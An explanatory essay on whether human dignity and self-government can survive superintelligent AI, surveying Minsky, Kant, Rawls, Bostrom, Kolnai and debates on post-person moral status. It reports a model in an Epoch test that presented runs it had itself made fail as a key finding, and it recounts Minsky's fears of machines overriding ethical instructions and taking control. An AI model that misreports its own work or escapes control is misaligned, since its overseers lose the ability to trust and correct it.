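# Human dignity and self-government when machines surpass human intelligence

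## What do dignity and self-government mean, and why might smarter machines threaten them?

Human dignity and self-government are old concerns of philosophy and politics. Computing raised the new question of whether either could survive if machines outdid people at every intellectual task. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a magazine reporter an answer that people in the field still quote. He said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would live only as long as the machines allowed, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

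The remark comes from Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), an article in *Life* about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a wooden block in another room and work out how to push it off a platform. The interviews raise three fears, which people who argue about AI often fail to keep separate. The first is of destruction, that a computer in charge of a country's nuclear defences might put its own efficiency above its duty to people and wipe them out. The second is of rule by machines. The scientists expected economic planners, generals and diplomats to hand more and more decisions to computers for the sake of speed and savings, until nobody could switch the machines off without crippling the country. The third is about human worth. Minsky's colleagues at MIT thought that even without a catastrophe, a machine cleverer than man would badly shake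 his sense of his own value.

The fear of losing self-government is separate from the fear of losing our sense of worth. A spaniel in a good home is alive, well fed and, by all appearances, untroubled about its worth, yet it lives entirely under someone else's rule. A mathematician whom nobody rules may still wonder what her purpose is after a computer takes a weekend to solve the problem she has spent her life on. The arguments that follow concern rule and worth. They leave out extinction, which would make every other question about human life moot and has a large literature of its own.

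### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest (quoted in Sparrow, 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). The breadth of its ability matters as much as the degree. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division, but the accountant still has to decide what to add up, talk a client out of a bad idea and notice when somebody is lying. A superintelligence would be better at those tasks too, and at strategy, persuasion and political judgement, which is why the idea bears on government. The definition leaves open whether such a mind would feel anything or wish anyone well.

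"Dignity" is harder to define because it covers two quite different things. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) separate status dignity from intrinsic dignity, also called inherent dignity.

Status dignity depends on rank, role or conduct, so a person can gain it and lose it. Rueda and colleagues count three varieties: the bearing of an aristocrat who acts as his high rank requires, the good manners of someone who behaves as others expect, and the merit of someone who acts virtuously and with self-respect. A judge has status dignity when the courtroom rises for her, and she loses it if she turns out to have taken bribes. Inherent dignity is the unearned worth that every human being has equally, including both the judge and the thief in the dock. A nurse respects a patient's inherent dignity by drawing the curtain around the bed even when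 the patient is unconscious.

Rueda and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, nothing can degrade inherent dignity, because it does not depend on anything that happens to a person. When people complain that someone has violated it, they usually mean that he treated another person as if she had none. A superintelligence could treat people that way, or unintentionally lead them to lose sight of their own worth. It could not take that worth away, unless human worth had depended on intelligence all along, which is a question about the grounds of dignity. Status dignity, however, can be lost. People whose standing comes from being the best at something can lose that standing when a machine does it better.

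Rueda and colleagues are wary of the word "dignity". The European Union's AI Act uses it six times without defining it, and ethicists have invoked it both for and against robots that care for the elderly. They argue that it often stands in for a plainer value, such as equality or autonomy, that would make a better argument. *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, by the philosopher Al-Rodhan, rather supports their point. It grounds dignity in a list that runs from reason and security to innovation and inclusiveness, and warns that moral reasoning may be marginalised once people treat human judgement as inferior to machine optimisation. That worry is serious, but it is mostly about who decides, which can be described in more exact words than "dignity".

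One of them is autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their life by their own reasons and values. A woman who leaves the family firm to become a nurse because she cares about the work acts autonomously, even if a careers adviser would have picked something better for her. (Immanuel Kant used the word more narrowly, for the capacity to give moral rules to oneself.) Taking advice does not threaten autonomy. A driver who follows a satnav has still chosen where to go. If the satnav also picked the destination, and the driver went along because it was usually right about where he would enjoy himself, it would be much less clear that the trip was his own choice.

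Self-government is the corresponding idea for a people, who govern themselves when they make, contest and revise the rules and decisions that bind them. A town governs itself when its residents vote for a bypass, argue over the route and reverse the decision two years later because the expected traffic never came. If a gifted engineer had planned the road without asking anyone, the road might have been better, but the town would not have governed itself in that matter. Being able to contest and revise decisions matters as much as voting on them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, on whom Sparrow draws, holds that every idea guiding a state must be open to challenge by people in every part of society.

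### How they come apart

People can lose one part of "human freedom and dignity" while keeping another. A prisoner in a humane jail has decent food, a doctor and guards who call him by his surname. His inherent dignity is intact and the staff respect it, but he has lost most of his autonomy because other people decide when he wakes, whom he sees and what work he does. A person can also have status dignity without much autonomy. A child king outranks everyone in the country, but adults still decide when he goes to bed.

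People can also have individual freedom without self-government. In Hong Kong in the 1970s, residents could choose their trade, religion and spouse, and read more or less what they liked, but London appointed their governor and they could not vote him out. A people can also govern itself through properly conducted votes and use them to ban a minority's religion.

Machines could likewise damage one of these goods and leave another intact. If an AI system ran the treasury, the courts and the army but otherwise left everyone alone, people would keep a good deal of private autonomy but have no self-government. If parliament stayed entirely human but every citizen let an AI adviser decide whom to marry and what to believe, the institutions of self-government would remain, but hardly anyone would be autonomous. A machine that only proved theorems would rule no one, but people who had built their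 lives on that work could still lose their standing. So even a sound argument that superintelligence would leave one of these goods untouched does not show that the others are safe.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The example of the theorems is now real. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 6 October the company released solutions to at least 372 more long-standing problems. It had given its AI agents about 4,000 problems, and each solution took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator Zvi (2026) cited a count that the release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems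 in mathematics. One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said often outpaced him. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics certified it within a day. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),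 he noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Some mathematicians have taken all this hard. About 70% of the 268 early-career mathematicians who answered an MIT survey doubted their future in the field more than they had in mid-July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. That is evidence about jobs more than about self-respect, though the two are hard to separate in a vocation like mathematics. More experienced mathematicians were calmer, at least in the summer, before the autumn's results. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. One of them, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, felt confident that AI would "very shortly" be superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. Many of the others were optimistic about their own work,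 and even some who expected machines to overtake them argued that this would not change why people want to do mathematics.

Machines have done less well at everyday professional work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees, not even the two models in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

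In an earlier round of the same exercise, in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models of the time met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge a human's work, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. One model, asked to run a pilot experiment, set a limit so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the systems under test.

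These models are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition because they fall short in too many domains. A computer can check whether a proof is right, but much of running a life or a country is more like planning the experiment, where someone has to notice that the question was badly put. The models seem weakest at the kind of judgement that ruling would most require, though Epoch's tasks are a long way from statecraft and provide only limited evidence about government. It is unclear how long this weakness will last. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because a model had become good enough at it for Epoch to hand over part of that work.

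Forecasts of when machines will surpass people in all areas still differ widely, and such forecasts have a poor record. In 1970 Minsky predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would then teach itself to genius level within months. Colleagues who thought this too soon told Darrach it would take fifteen years. Early in 2026 Al-Rodhan reported that experts expected human-level AI between about 2030 and 2035, and that several prominent figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, thought superintelligence could come by 2040. He added that sceptics see fundamental limits, or hype. By November, after the results in mathematics, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

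Minsky's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust forecast dates, but a weaker reason to think that machines will never surpass human intelligence, since the robot that so impressed his generation understood about 100 words of English. The philosophical arguments depend only on the prospect of such machines, not on when they arrive.

### Why suppose that the machine is kind?

They also work best with an assumption that may look naive, that the superintelligence is benevolent and reliably cares about human interests. Older texts call such a system "Friendly AI". Making this assumption doesn't require believing it will come true. Minsky himself warned that benevolence wasn't guaranteed unless people found a way to guarantee it. He thought a computer able to write its own programs could write one that overrode its ethical instructions, even without malice.

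Assuming that the machine is kind and capable helps identify what people object to. Someone who dislikes arranged marriage only because matchmakers choose badly would accept a brilliant matchmaker, but someone who thinks people should choose their own spouses would still object. Considering a hostile superintelligence wouldn't separate these two kinds of objection, because everyone would oppose it. But suppose a machine cured diseases, kept the peace, made fewer mistakes than any cabinet and treated everyone gently. If something were still wrong with living under it, the wrong would have to lie in the rule itself or in being so thoroughly outclassed. Sparrow thinks something would be wrong, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. A reader who judges governments purely by results may find nothing wrong.

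There is also a practical reason to consider friendly machines. Sparrow observes that most people who worry about the dangers of AI try to make it friendly. If they succeed, the questions about self-government and dignity will remain. Zvi concluded from this in *AI #197*, in December 2026, that if nobody has a good plan for living with even a well-disposed superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one. People would also be more tempted to obey a kind machine than a hostile one. In November 2026, leaders of the AI industry publicly disagreed about whether to hand power to a wise and friendly machine.

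"Kind" is ambiguous, because caring about people's interests is different from deferring to their choices. A benevolent superintelligence might decide that running their own affairs is among the things people most need, and let them do so even when they make mistakes. They would then be making their own decisions, but only because the superintelligence allowed it.

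## Does human dignity depend on being the most intelligent beings?

If humans' inherent dignity depended on being more intelligent than everything else on Earth, more intelligent machines would threaten it. A few accounts of dignity do make it depend on this, or on something close to it. The most influential accounts do not, but several of them imply that a sufficiently capable machine would have dignity too, which their supporters may not have wanted.

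### Superiority

The Roman statesman Cicero wrote of the dignity of the whole human race, at a time when the word usually meant a man's rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, he based it on the human ability to study, reflect and learn that a life of physical pleasure is beneath us, whereas animals follow their senses. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that this gives people a standard to live up to but no claims on one another. A glutton could learn from Cicero that he should eat less, but not that his neighbour has no right to enslave him.

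The political theorist George Kateb holds a related modern view: individual people have equal status, and the human species has a stature "beyond comparison" with other species. A superintelligence would not affect Cicero's comparison of humans with cows, but it would challenge the claim that humans are beyond comparison much more, at least where intellect is concerned.

In *Humanity without superiority*, Schneider thinks people should stop looking for what makes humans better. He recalls the country parsons of nineteenth-century England, whose popular books taught readers to see God's direct handiwork in the local plants and animals. When Darwin offered a different explanation, many of those readers lost their faith altogether. Someone who bases human worth on language or mathematics runs a similar risk. Schneider also raises a moral objection, taken from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that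 colonial rulers used their supposed superiority to justify enslaving people they counted as less than human.

### Reason and moral personality

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that persons have a worth beyond any price, and that we must therefore treat them as ends and never merely as means. He based this worth on their capacity for reason and moral agency. Bostrom (2008) points out in *Dignity and Enhancement* that Kant did not think of dignity as a quantity, so nobody can have more or less of it. A mind that reasons far better than ours would therefore not reduce our dignity. A shop assistant who returns a dropped wallet because keeping it would be wrong acts just as fully as a moral agent even if a machine can reason about ethics far better than she can.

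But Kant thought that we owe respect to all and only persons, and by persons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect, he meant rational autonomous agents, not humans as such. That leaves out small children and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, a problem that Bostrom says Kant largely ignored. It also includes any machine that is a rational autonomous agent. Rueda and colleagues describe a small debate about whether machines could have dignity. John-Stewart Gordon argued that an AI with the right properties could have it in Kant's sense, and Kęstutis Mosakas added that neither the AI's material nor its origin would count against it. Carmen Krämer would rather keep the word "dignity" out of robot ethics, because she thinks it confuses the discussion of what we owe to machines.

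*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) outlines two views on whether AI systems can be moral agents. One holds that a system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality and normative judgement. The other holds that current systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they do what reasons require without acting because of those reasons. A parrot that says "sorry" after biting someone, for example, follows good manners without understanding why it should apologise. The sceptics may well be right about current systems, but that wouldn't settle whether later ones could be moral agents. Superintelligence alone wouldn't settle it either, because a machine could be brilliant at solving problems and still not grasp why it ought to keep a promise.

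Any account that bases dignity on a capacity faces another difficulty, even without machines. Some people reason better than others, and some have a keener sense of right and wrong, so the account has to explain why everyone has equal worth.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, answered with an example from geometry. A point (*x*, *y*) lies inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0) when *x*² + *y*² is less than 1. The points (0, 0) and (0.9, 0) are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, meaning that a thing either has it or lacks it, even though it depends on quantities that vary.

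Rawls thought the range property that matters for justice is being a moral person. A moral person can form a conception of her own good, roughly a plan of life, and has a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. She needs these capacities only to a minimum degree, and the potential for them is enough, so infants count too. An exceptional sense of justice is a natural asset, like a good singing voice. It may qualify someone to be a judge, with whatever benefits properly go with the job, but it doesn't entitle her to more basic liberty than anyone else.

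Because this view sets a threshold, people who meet it would keep their standing even if machines surpassed them. A machine with a finer sense of justice than any human judge would also meet the threshold, without pushing anyone else below it. Rawls summed up his position as "Those who can give justice are owed justice", which does not mention biology. But he was writing about human beings, and he remarked elsewhere in the book that superior or inferior natures would probably need a different idea of autonomy from ours, so it would be rash to cite him as a supporter of rights for machines.

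Many philosophers think the circle analogy is a trick. Andersson (2022) collects their objections in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*. The simplest, from Thomas Christiano, is that if a capacity gives people their status because it is valuable, having more of it should be more valuable. The minimum voting age works as a threshold because nobody thinks an 80-year-old is more entitled to vote than a 20-year-old. The critics ask why moral worth should work like the voting age rather than like gold, whose value rises with its weight.

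Andersson replies that Rawls was asking a narrower question than his critics suppose. Rawls's principles set fair terms for people who take part in a common system of cooperation, so what matters is the ability to understand shared rules and the willingness to keep them. Andersson adds that differences above this minimum come largely from luck, which is a poor reason for ranking people. This seems a good defence of equality among humans. It looks weaker in an economy where machines do nearly all the work, because people could still keep the rules but might have little left to contribute. It is harder still to say whether a being far above the minimum could matter more than we do.

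### God's image, the human family and relationships

In some accounts, people don't have to pass a test to have dignity. Bostrom writes that in medieval Christianity, human dignity came from God having made man in his image, with some share in divine reason and might. Theologians saw signs of it in man's free will, his immortal soul, his upright posture and his position at the centre of the universe. Christians kept the doctrine after astronomers showed that humans are not at the centre.

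People who believe that human dignity comes from being made in God's image could probably keep that belief after a superintelligence arrives. The doctrine concerns who made human beings and in whose likeness, and a more intelligent machine would change neither. The tradition also did not always rank humans highest. The best-known Renaissance text on the subject is a 1486 speech by Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, later titled *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the scholar Brian Copenhaver's reading that the speech was largely about how people might raise their status by becoming angels. That ambition makes sense only if angels outrank humans. However, the doctrine gives unbelievers no reason to accept human dignity.

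The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms the inherent dignity of "all members of the human family", a statement that religious and non-religious people can both accept. If dignity rests on membership itself, a newborn baby has it, as does a man in a coma, and more intelligent machines would not take it away. But this account also excludes every machine, however wise or gentle, and this is its weakest point. If a machine could suffer, keep promises and grieve for its friends, denying it any dignity because of its ancestry would look uncomfortably like denying a man a vote because of his father's trade. Rueda and colleagues think that inherent dignity, understood as something only humans have, depends on a belief that humans are superior to other species. That doesn't follow, because people can value a group for other reasons, as parents don't value their own children for being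 superior to the neighbours'. But someone who values membership for its own sake still has to explain why a biological species should matter so much.

The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf started instead from how people deal with one another. Anyone who says "you must let me speak" treats the listener as someone who can answer for his actions, because otherwise addressing him would be pointless. People who make demands on one another therefore grant one another a basic standing, even while they quarrel. Pufendorf noticed that a man facing an arrogant bully typically protests that he is a man and not a dog. Darwall has developed this into a theory of dignity as the authority to make claims on others.

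Differences in intelligence hardly matter on this account. A caretaker can tell a Nobel laureate to move her car, and her prize gives her no grounds to refuse. A machine that could make and respond to such demands would presumably have standing too. The danger is that a superintelligence might talk to people kindly without expecting them to answer for anything, as a good vet talks to a spaniel. Pufendorf could reply that this would insult people without removing their standing, since they would go on making claims on one another whatever the machine thought of them.

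Schneider reaches a similar position. He mentions Confucian accounts that place human value in roles and relationships, and he himself holds that people have value because they are valuable to themselves and to each other. The argument is thin and would not persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion, but it has the merit that no discovery about machines could refute it.

### Bostrom, Kolnai and the posthuman

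Bostrom's own essay concentrates on what he called "Dignity as a Quality", an excellence that some have more of than others, and sets aside the equal dignity of all persons. He wrote it for a volume that the US President's Council on Bioethics commissioned, when critics were arguing that using drugs and implants to enhance human abilities would degrade people.

He took the idea from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai (d. 1973). Kolnai associated this quality with composure, restraint, a certain distance and quiet self-assertion, and thought the natural response to it was something like a bow. He found it in people, but also in cats, bulls, elephants and the high plateau of Old Castile. Dignity in this sense therefore doesn't depend on being the most intelligent beings.

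Bostrom argued that technology could increase a person's dignity. Someone with better concentration and self-control, for example, would depend less on television and bear discomfort more calmly. The motive for using the technology also matters. A person who takes a drug to sharpen her mind because she saw it advertised is acting in a rather undignified way. If she takes it in pursuit of an ideal she has thought about and made her own, the resulting trait may be more truly hers than one she was born with.

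He also considered the worry that humans would lose dignity by becoming the second-most advanced species. He conceded that they would lose rank, and that individuals at the top of their fields might lose whatever special dignity comes with that position. But he saw no reason why humanity as a whole should lose dignity as a quality. If an undistinguished person can gain some dignity from belonging to the same species as Michelangelo, then perhaps all of us could gain more from belonging to a wider group of earthly life with even more illustrious members. This argument is ingenious, but it may prove the opposite of what he wanted, because most people would feel that they had gained very little from belonging to the wider group, which suggests that they never gained much from sharing a species with Michelangelo.

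Bostrom ends the essay by imagining a "Plastic World", whose superintelligent inhabitants can reshape themselves and their surroundings almost at will. With disease and poverty gone, they could attend to what he calls quiet values, such as the majesty of a redwood forest or the decline of a melting snowman. They would have a "dignity of the strong", which means restraining themselves when nothing else does.

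Charles Rubin replied, in an essay available from The New Atlantis (2008), that Bostrom was wrong to treat Kolnai as an ally. Kolnai, a Catholic convert and firm opponent of utopias, thought that dignity required people to endure what they get without necessarily coming to like it. He saw the core of indignity as a refusal to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be. Beings who can change anything have nothing to endure, and Rubin also doubted that they would restrain themselves. When kings showed mercy in the past, they had religious duties to consider and knew that their luck might turn.

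Rubin is surely right about what Kolnai would have thought, but he is not quite fair to Bostrom. He accuses Bostrom of passing over Kolnai's warnings, although Bostrom quotes the central one at length and asks whether a perfected world would make dignity pointless. Rubin also says that Bostrom's posthumans would endlessly revise their beliefs and hold no convictions, but Bostrom had mentioned this as a possible loss of dignity in modern culture. And Bostrom's posthumans would still have to put up with one another, because no technology guarantees that love will be returned.

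The disagreement is over whether dignity requires hardship that nobody chose. Hospitals don't withhold morphine so that patients can show dignity in suffering, and Bostrom thinks that relief from unbearable pain can make a dying person more dignified. Yet Kolnai's view seems partly right, and it has an odd implication. If dignity lies in how we bear what we can't change, people living alongside superior machines would have more opportunity for it than the machines would.

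### Answerability

*Dignity as Answerability*, a paper from 2026, also bases dignity on a human weakness. It argues that attempts to base dignity on special human traits have collapsed, because AI now equals or beats people at the behaviour by which institutions measure intelligence, self-control and respect for norms. But human beings still build their identities around their norms, which makes them responsible as well as biased, rigid and capable of historic atrocities. Dignity, on this view, is the burden of being answerable, "a position to occupy, not a property to claim". When only the outcome counts, institutions would rather have the AI act and a human being take the blame, which the paper calls "moral buffering". A loan officer who passes on a computer's refusal and then takes the angry phone call is a rough example.

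*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) similarly argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, respect for dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. It argues that a machine's verdict would be an injustice even if human experts agreed that it was right.

This view is attractive because a machine can't take away dignity based on answerability just by being clever. But the collapse it starts from affects only accounts of dignity that require humans to rank first. Kant and Rawls asked whether people have certain capacities, and a machine's good behaviour has no bearing on that. Answerability is also a poor basis for the dignity of people who can't answer for anything, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. Most people would call the loan officer a scapegoat because he answers for a decision he didn't make, so being answerable seems dignified only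 when it comes with some real power to decide.

### Is the word worth keeping?

Rueda and colleagues distrust the word "dignity", which is understandable given how many accounts of it there are. They argue that it hides plainer values and often works as a slogan, stirring strong feelings against a technology, such as autonomous weapons, and ending the discussion before anyone has given a reason. They also note that the concept has Western and Christian roots and may not suit a global ethics of AI.

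Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, replied with *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* in April 2025. He argues that the way to deal with a complicated word is to define it. He observes that "ethics" and "artificial intelligence" are also Western terms, and that nobody proposes to drop them. His best point is the political one that the word "dignity" entered international law to help prevent atrocities, and anyone who wants to remove it should first have something better to put in its place. His charge that the critics rely on dignity for their own right to speak is less convincing, because a person can have a right while thinking that it has a different basis.

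Rueda and colleagues mainly object to using the word "dignity" vaguely, though Green writes as though they wanted to banish it. The two positions are largely compatible. A declaration of human rights benefits from a word that Catholics, Kantians and Confucians can all accept for their own reasons, but a health official deciding whether a robot may bathe elderly patients needs to know whether the objection is to lost privacy, loneliness or something else. The vagueness may cause more problems if machines start to look like candidates for dignity, because a law protecting "human beings" and a law protecting "rational agents" would then cover different things.

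### When skill is cheap

Status dignity is much more vulnerable to intelligent machines than inherent dignity is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), the philosophers Tamez and Symons use the example of an invented appellate judge named Cynthia. A stranger who doesn't know who she is spits near her feet while she is on her way to lunch. He insults her as a person but doesn't harm her dignity as a judge, because that dignity is tied to the courtroom, the robes and the public's trust in her office.

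That trust depends partly on judges giving reasons. Courts already use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, and Tamez and Symons fear that such tools will turn judges into supervisors of a machine's output. Judges who rely on a score may lose the habit of reasoning for themselves. They may also find a number hard to ignore. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, judges still relied heavily on them. When a tool is opaque, a judge looks passive if she follows it and defensive or irrational if she overrules it. A trusted colleague would argue with her until she had thought the matter through. Tamez and Symons would let AI do the work of a clerk, provided it explains its suggestions and a trained human judge decides.

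Tamez and Symons also face the objection that better justice would justify some loss of judicial dignity. They answer that the benefits are still too uncertain, since the tools learn from flawed data and favour one philosophy of punishment, and that people in court need to be able to question how a decision was made. The first part of this answer would no longer hold if the machine became good enough. If it sentenced more fairly than any judge and explained its decisions clearly to everyone in the room, no defendant should have to spend an extra month in prison to protect the standing of the judiciary. The defendant would still have an interest in challenging the decision and in having somebody answer for it. Tamez and Symons concede that it can be good for some roles to lose dignity.

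For people who aren't judges, the loss may be more private. Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good a society can provide for. A person has it when she believes that her plans are worth carrying out and that she can carry them out. To believe this, she needs activities that stretch her abilities and at least one group of people who appreciate what she does. He wrote that the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant. A town choir doesn't disband because better singers have made recordings, and its members don't feel ashamed of being worse than professionals they never hoped to equal.

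This is encouraging only up to a point. Rawls also held that shame depends on what a person has set out to do. A mathematician who loves working on problems with friends can carry on much as the choir does, but one who planned to prove something before anyone else has lost the purpose of that plan. Rawls's groups also depend on members continuing to enjoy one another's efforts, and people may lose patience with a friend's poems when a machine will write better ones on request. Professions have a further problem because doctors and judges, unlike an amateur choir, receive much of their esteem from other people's need for them.

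## Could a superintelligent machine matter more, morally, than a human being?

People could keep all their dignity and still find that a machine had a stronger claim to assistance than they did. Most people already rank beings this way. If a house is on fire and they can save only the cat or the lodger, they save the lodger, though they think the cat matters too. Philosophers would say the lodger has higher moral status, which is the degree to which a being's interests or rights count for its own sake. They usually credit ordinary adults with "full" moral status, as though nothing could have more.

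### Rescue and sacrifice

A being with higher moral status than ours would take priority over us in a rescue, and sacrificing us for its sake would be easier to justify. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening essay in the collection *Rethinking Moral Status*, uses the example of a runaway trolley that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill five sheep. Most people would divert it. If the main track instead held a being that ranked as far above humans as humans rank above sheep, and the side track held five people, the same reasoning would permit diverting the trolley to kill the five people.

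Even full moral status doesn't protect people absolutely. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. McMahan concludes that protection against sacrifice comes in degrees. If, for example, killing one innocent person were justified to save ten thousand others, a being with higher status might be one that nobody could rightly kill even to save that many people.

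### Is there anything above a person?

The debate about higher status began with enhanced humans. In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that genetic changes or brain implants could turn people into "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons have. He understood a person, roughly as Kant did, as a being that can act on reasons, answer to others and hold them to account. Like Rawls with his range property, he took the threshold view, that once a being has enough of a capacity, having more doesn't raise its status. Someone whose powers of reasoning had doubled would therefore be an enhanced person with the same moral status as other persons. Buchanan added that nobody had managed to describe what a higher threshold would be like.

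Agar replies that there could be another threshold further up. In a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes, knowing a little more Spanish than one's classmates makes no difference, but a student who improves enough moves up a class. The equality of all human persons is compatible with such a threshold, because nobody has yet met a being far above the human range.

Agar thinks it is unsurprising that nobody can describe the next class of moral status. If it requires a kind of reasoning, anyone who truly understood the requirement could do that reasoning, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. We would have to take the word of sincere beings who reason better than we do, much as Agar accepts mathematicians' word that 0.99 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

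Agar argues by induction that beings who reason much better than humans would probably discover a level of moral status above that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and there is no known limit to how far practical reasoning can improve. He thinks it would be surprising if no further improvement led to a higher level. He considers this a better inference than the one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which starts from a single inhabited planet.

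Three cases are very few, and one of them, the rock, has no moral status at all. The steps between them also look like differences in kind, since sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and people can answer for what they do, unlike sheep. Better reasoning is only more of something people already have. Mathematicians earn our trust with proofs that other people can check, but Agar's argument implies that no human could check a proof of higher moral status.

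David DeGrazia had challenged Buchanan differently, by imagining a population of genetically modified "post-persons" in 2145 who learn ten or twelve languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They might see us much as we see dogs. A trained dog is slightly accountable, because its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite her friends, but we don't think this makes it a person. The post-persons could likewise say that our inconsistent moral conduct doesn't qualify us for their moral status.

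DeGrazia concluded that anyone who ranks persons above animals for their moral capacities should accept that post-persons could rank above persons. He tentatively preferred to drop levels of moral status. All beings that can feel would count, and any differences in how we should treat them would come from their interests and capacities. On this view, people in an overloaded lifeboat may throw a dog overboard because a person would lose more by dying, without assuming that persons have a higher status.

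Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further and argues that anyone who believes in a threshold of respect must rank post-persons above ordinary people. If full status is the maximum and post-persons have it, ordinary people must drop to partial status. But Terrill defines post-persons as having higher status than ours, so the argument can't show that any enhanced being would be a post-person.

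Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, answered DeGrazia that being able to respond to reasons at all makes a moral difference that no increase in the ability could match. Others must reason with such a being instead of manipulating it, and they need special grounds for coercing it. If each increase in the ability raised a being's status, there would be endless ranks, including among humans. If there is instead one new threshold, somebody has to say where it is. Buchanan's argument seems stronger to me. Humans could argue with post-persons, even if we usually lost, while a dog trained to come when called can't argue about whether it should have to.

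### Would it be wrong to create such beings?

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they behaved perfectly. He assumes that they would never abuse their power and would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, so his argument also applies to a benevolent superintelligence. The danger is that morality might then protect ordinary people less than it does now. We accept that people may occasionally have to die in a supreme emergency. We don't accept that researchers may kill a person to develop a treatment, but they do kill rhesus monkeys to develop drugs that human patients then get first. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities", and expects that post-persons would find many that justified sacrificing ordinary people. Since nobody has a duty to create beings with such great moral needs, he concludes that we shouldn't create them.

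Agar's argument depends on why researchers may not kill people for useful knowledge. One possible reason is that people can reason and answer for themselves, which would remain true however many superior beings arrived. Agar prefers the explanation that people have the highest status of anyone involved, which would stop being true once superior beings arrived. His evidence is that higher beings may generally use lower ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits. Yet it would be strange if a hospital patient lost her protection because somebody had switched on a machine in another country, since what protects her is surely something about her.

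Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but sees a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Our existence makes monkeys worse off partly because people mistreat them, but Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world where people have only ever treated animals as morality allows, and it isn't clear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without people.

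Douglas also imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world with only other animals. People would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich lives, so it isn't obvious that the observer should leave them out. He had argued earlier that Buchanan's defence against these worries fails. He suggested instead that even if ordinary people lost some of their immunity to being sacrificed, the distribution of immunity among all beings, including the new ones, need not be worse.

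Douglas's example would persuade someone with no stake in the outcome, but the people deciding whether to build a superintelligence are in the position of the animals and may reasonably give that some weight. When Ingmar Persson accused Agar of bias towards ordinary humans, Agar replied that justice puts the worst off first and that ordinary humans would probably be the worst off in a mixed society, according to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*.

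DeGrazia's proposal to drop levels of moral status would not make people much safer because, as Douglas pointed out, even if everyone's interests counted equally, others would owe more to a being with more or stronger interests than ours. He added that we may not want to be outranked, but that is no evidence that we can't be.

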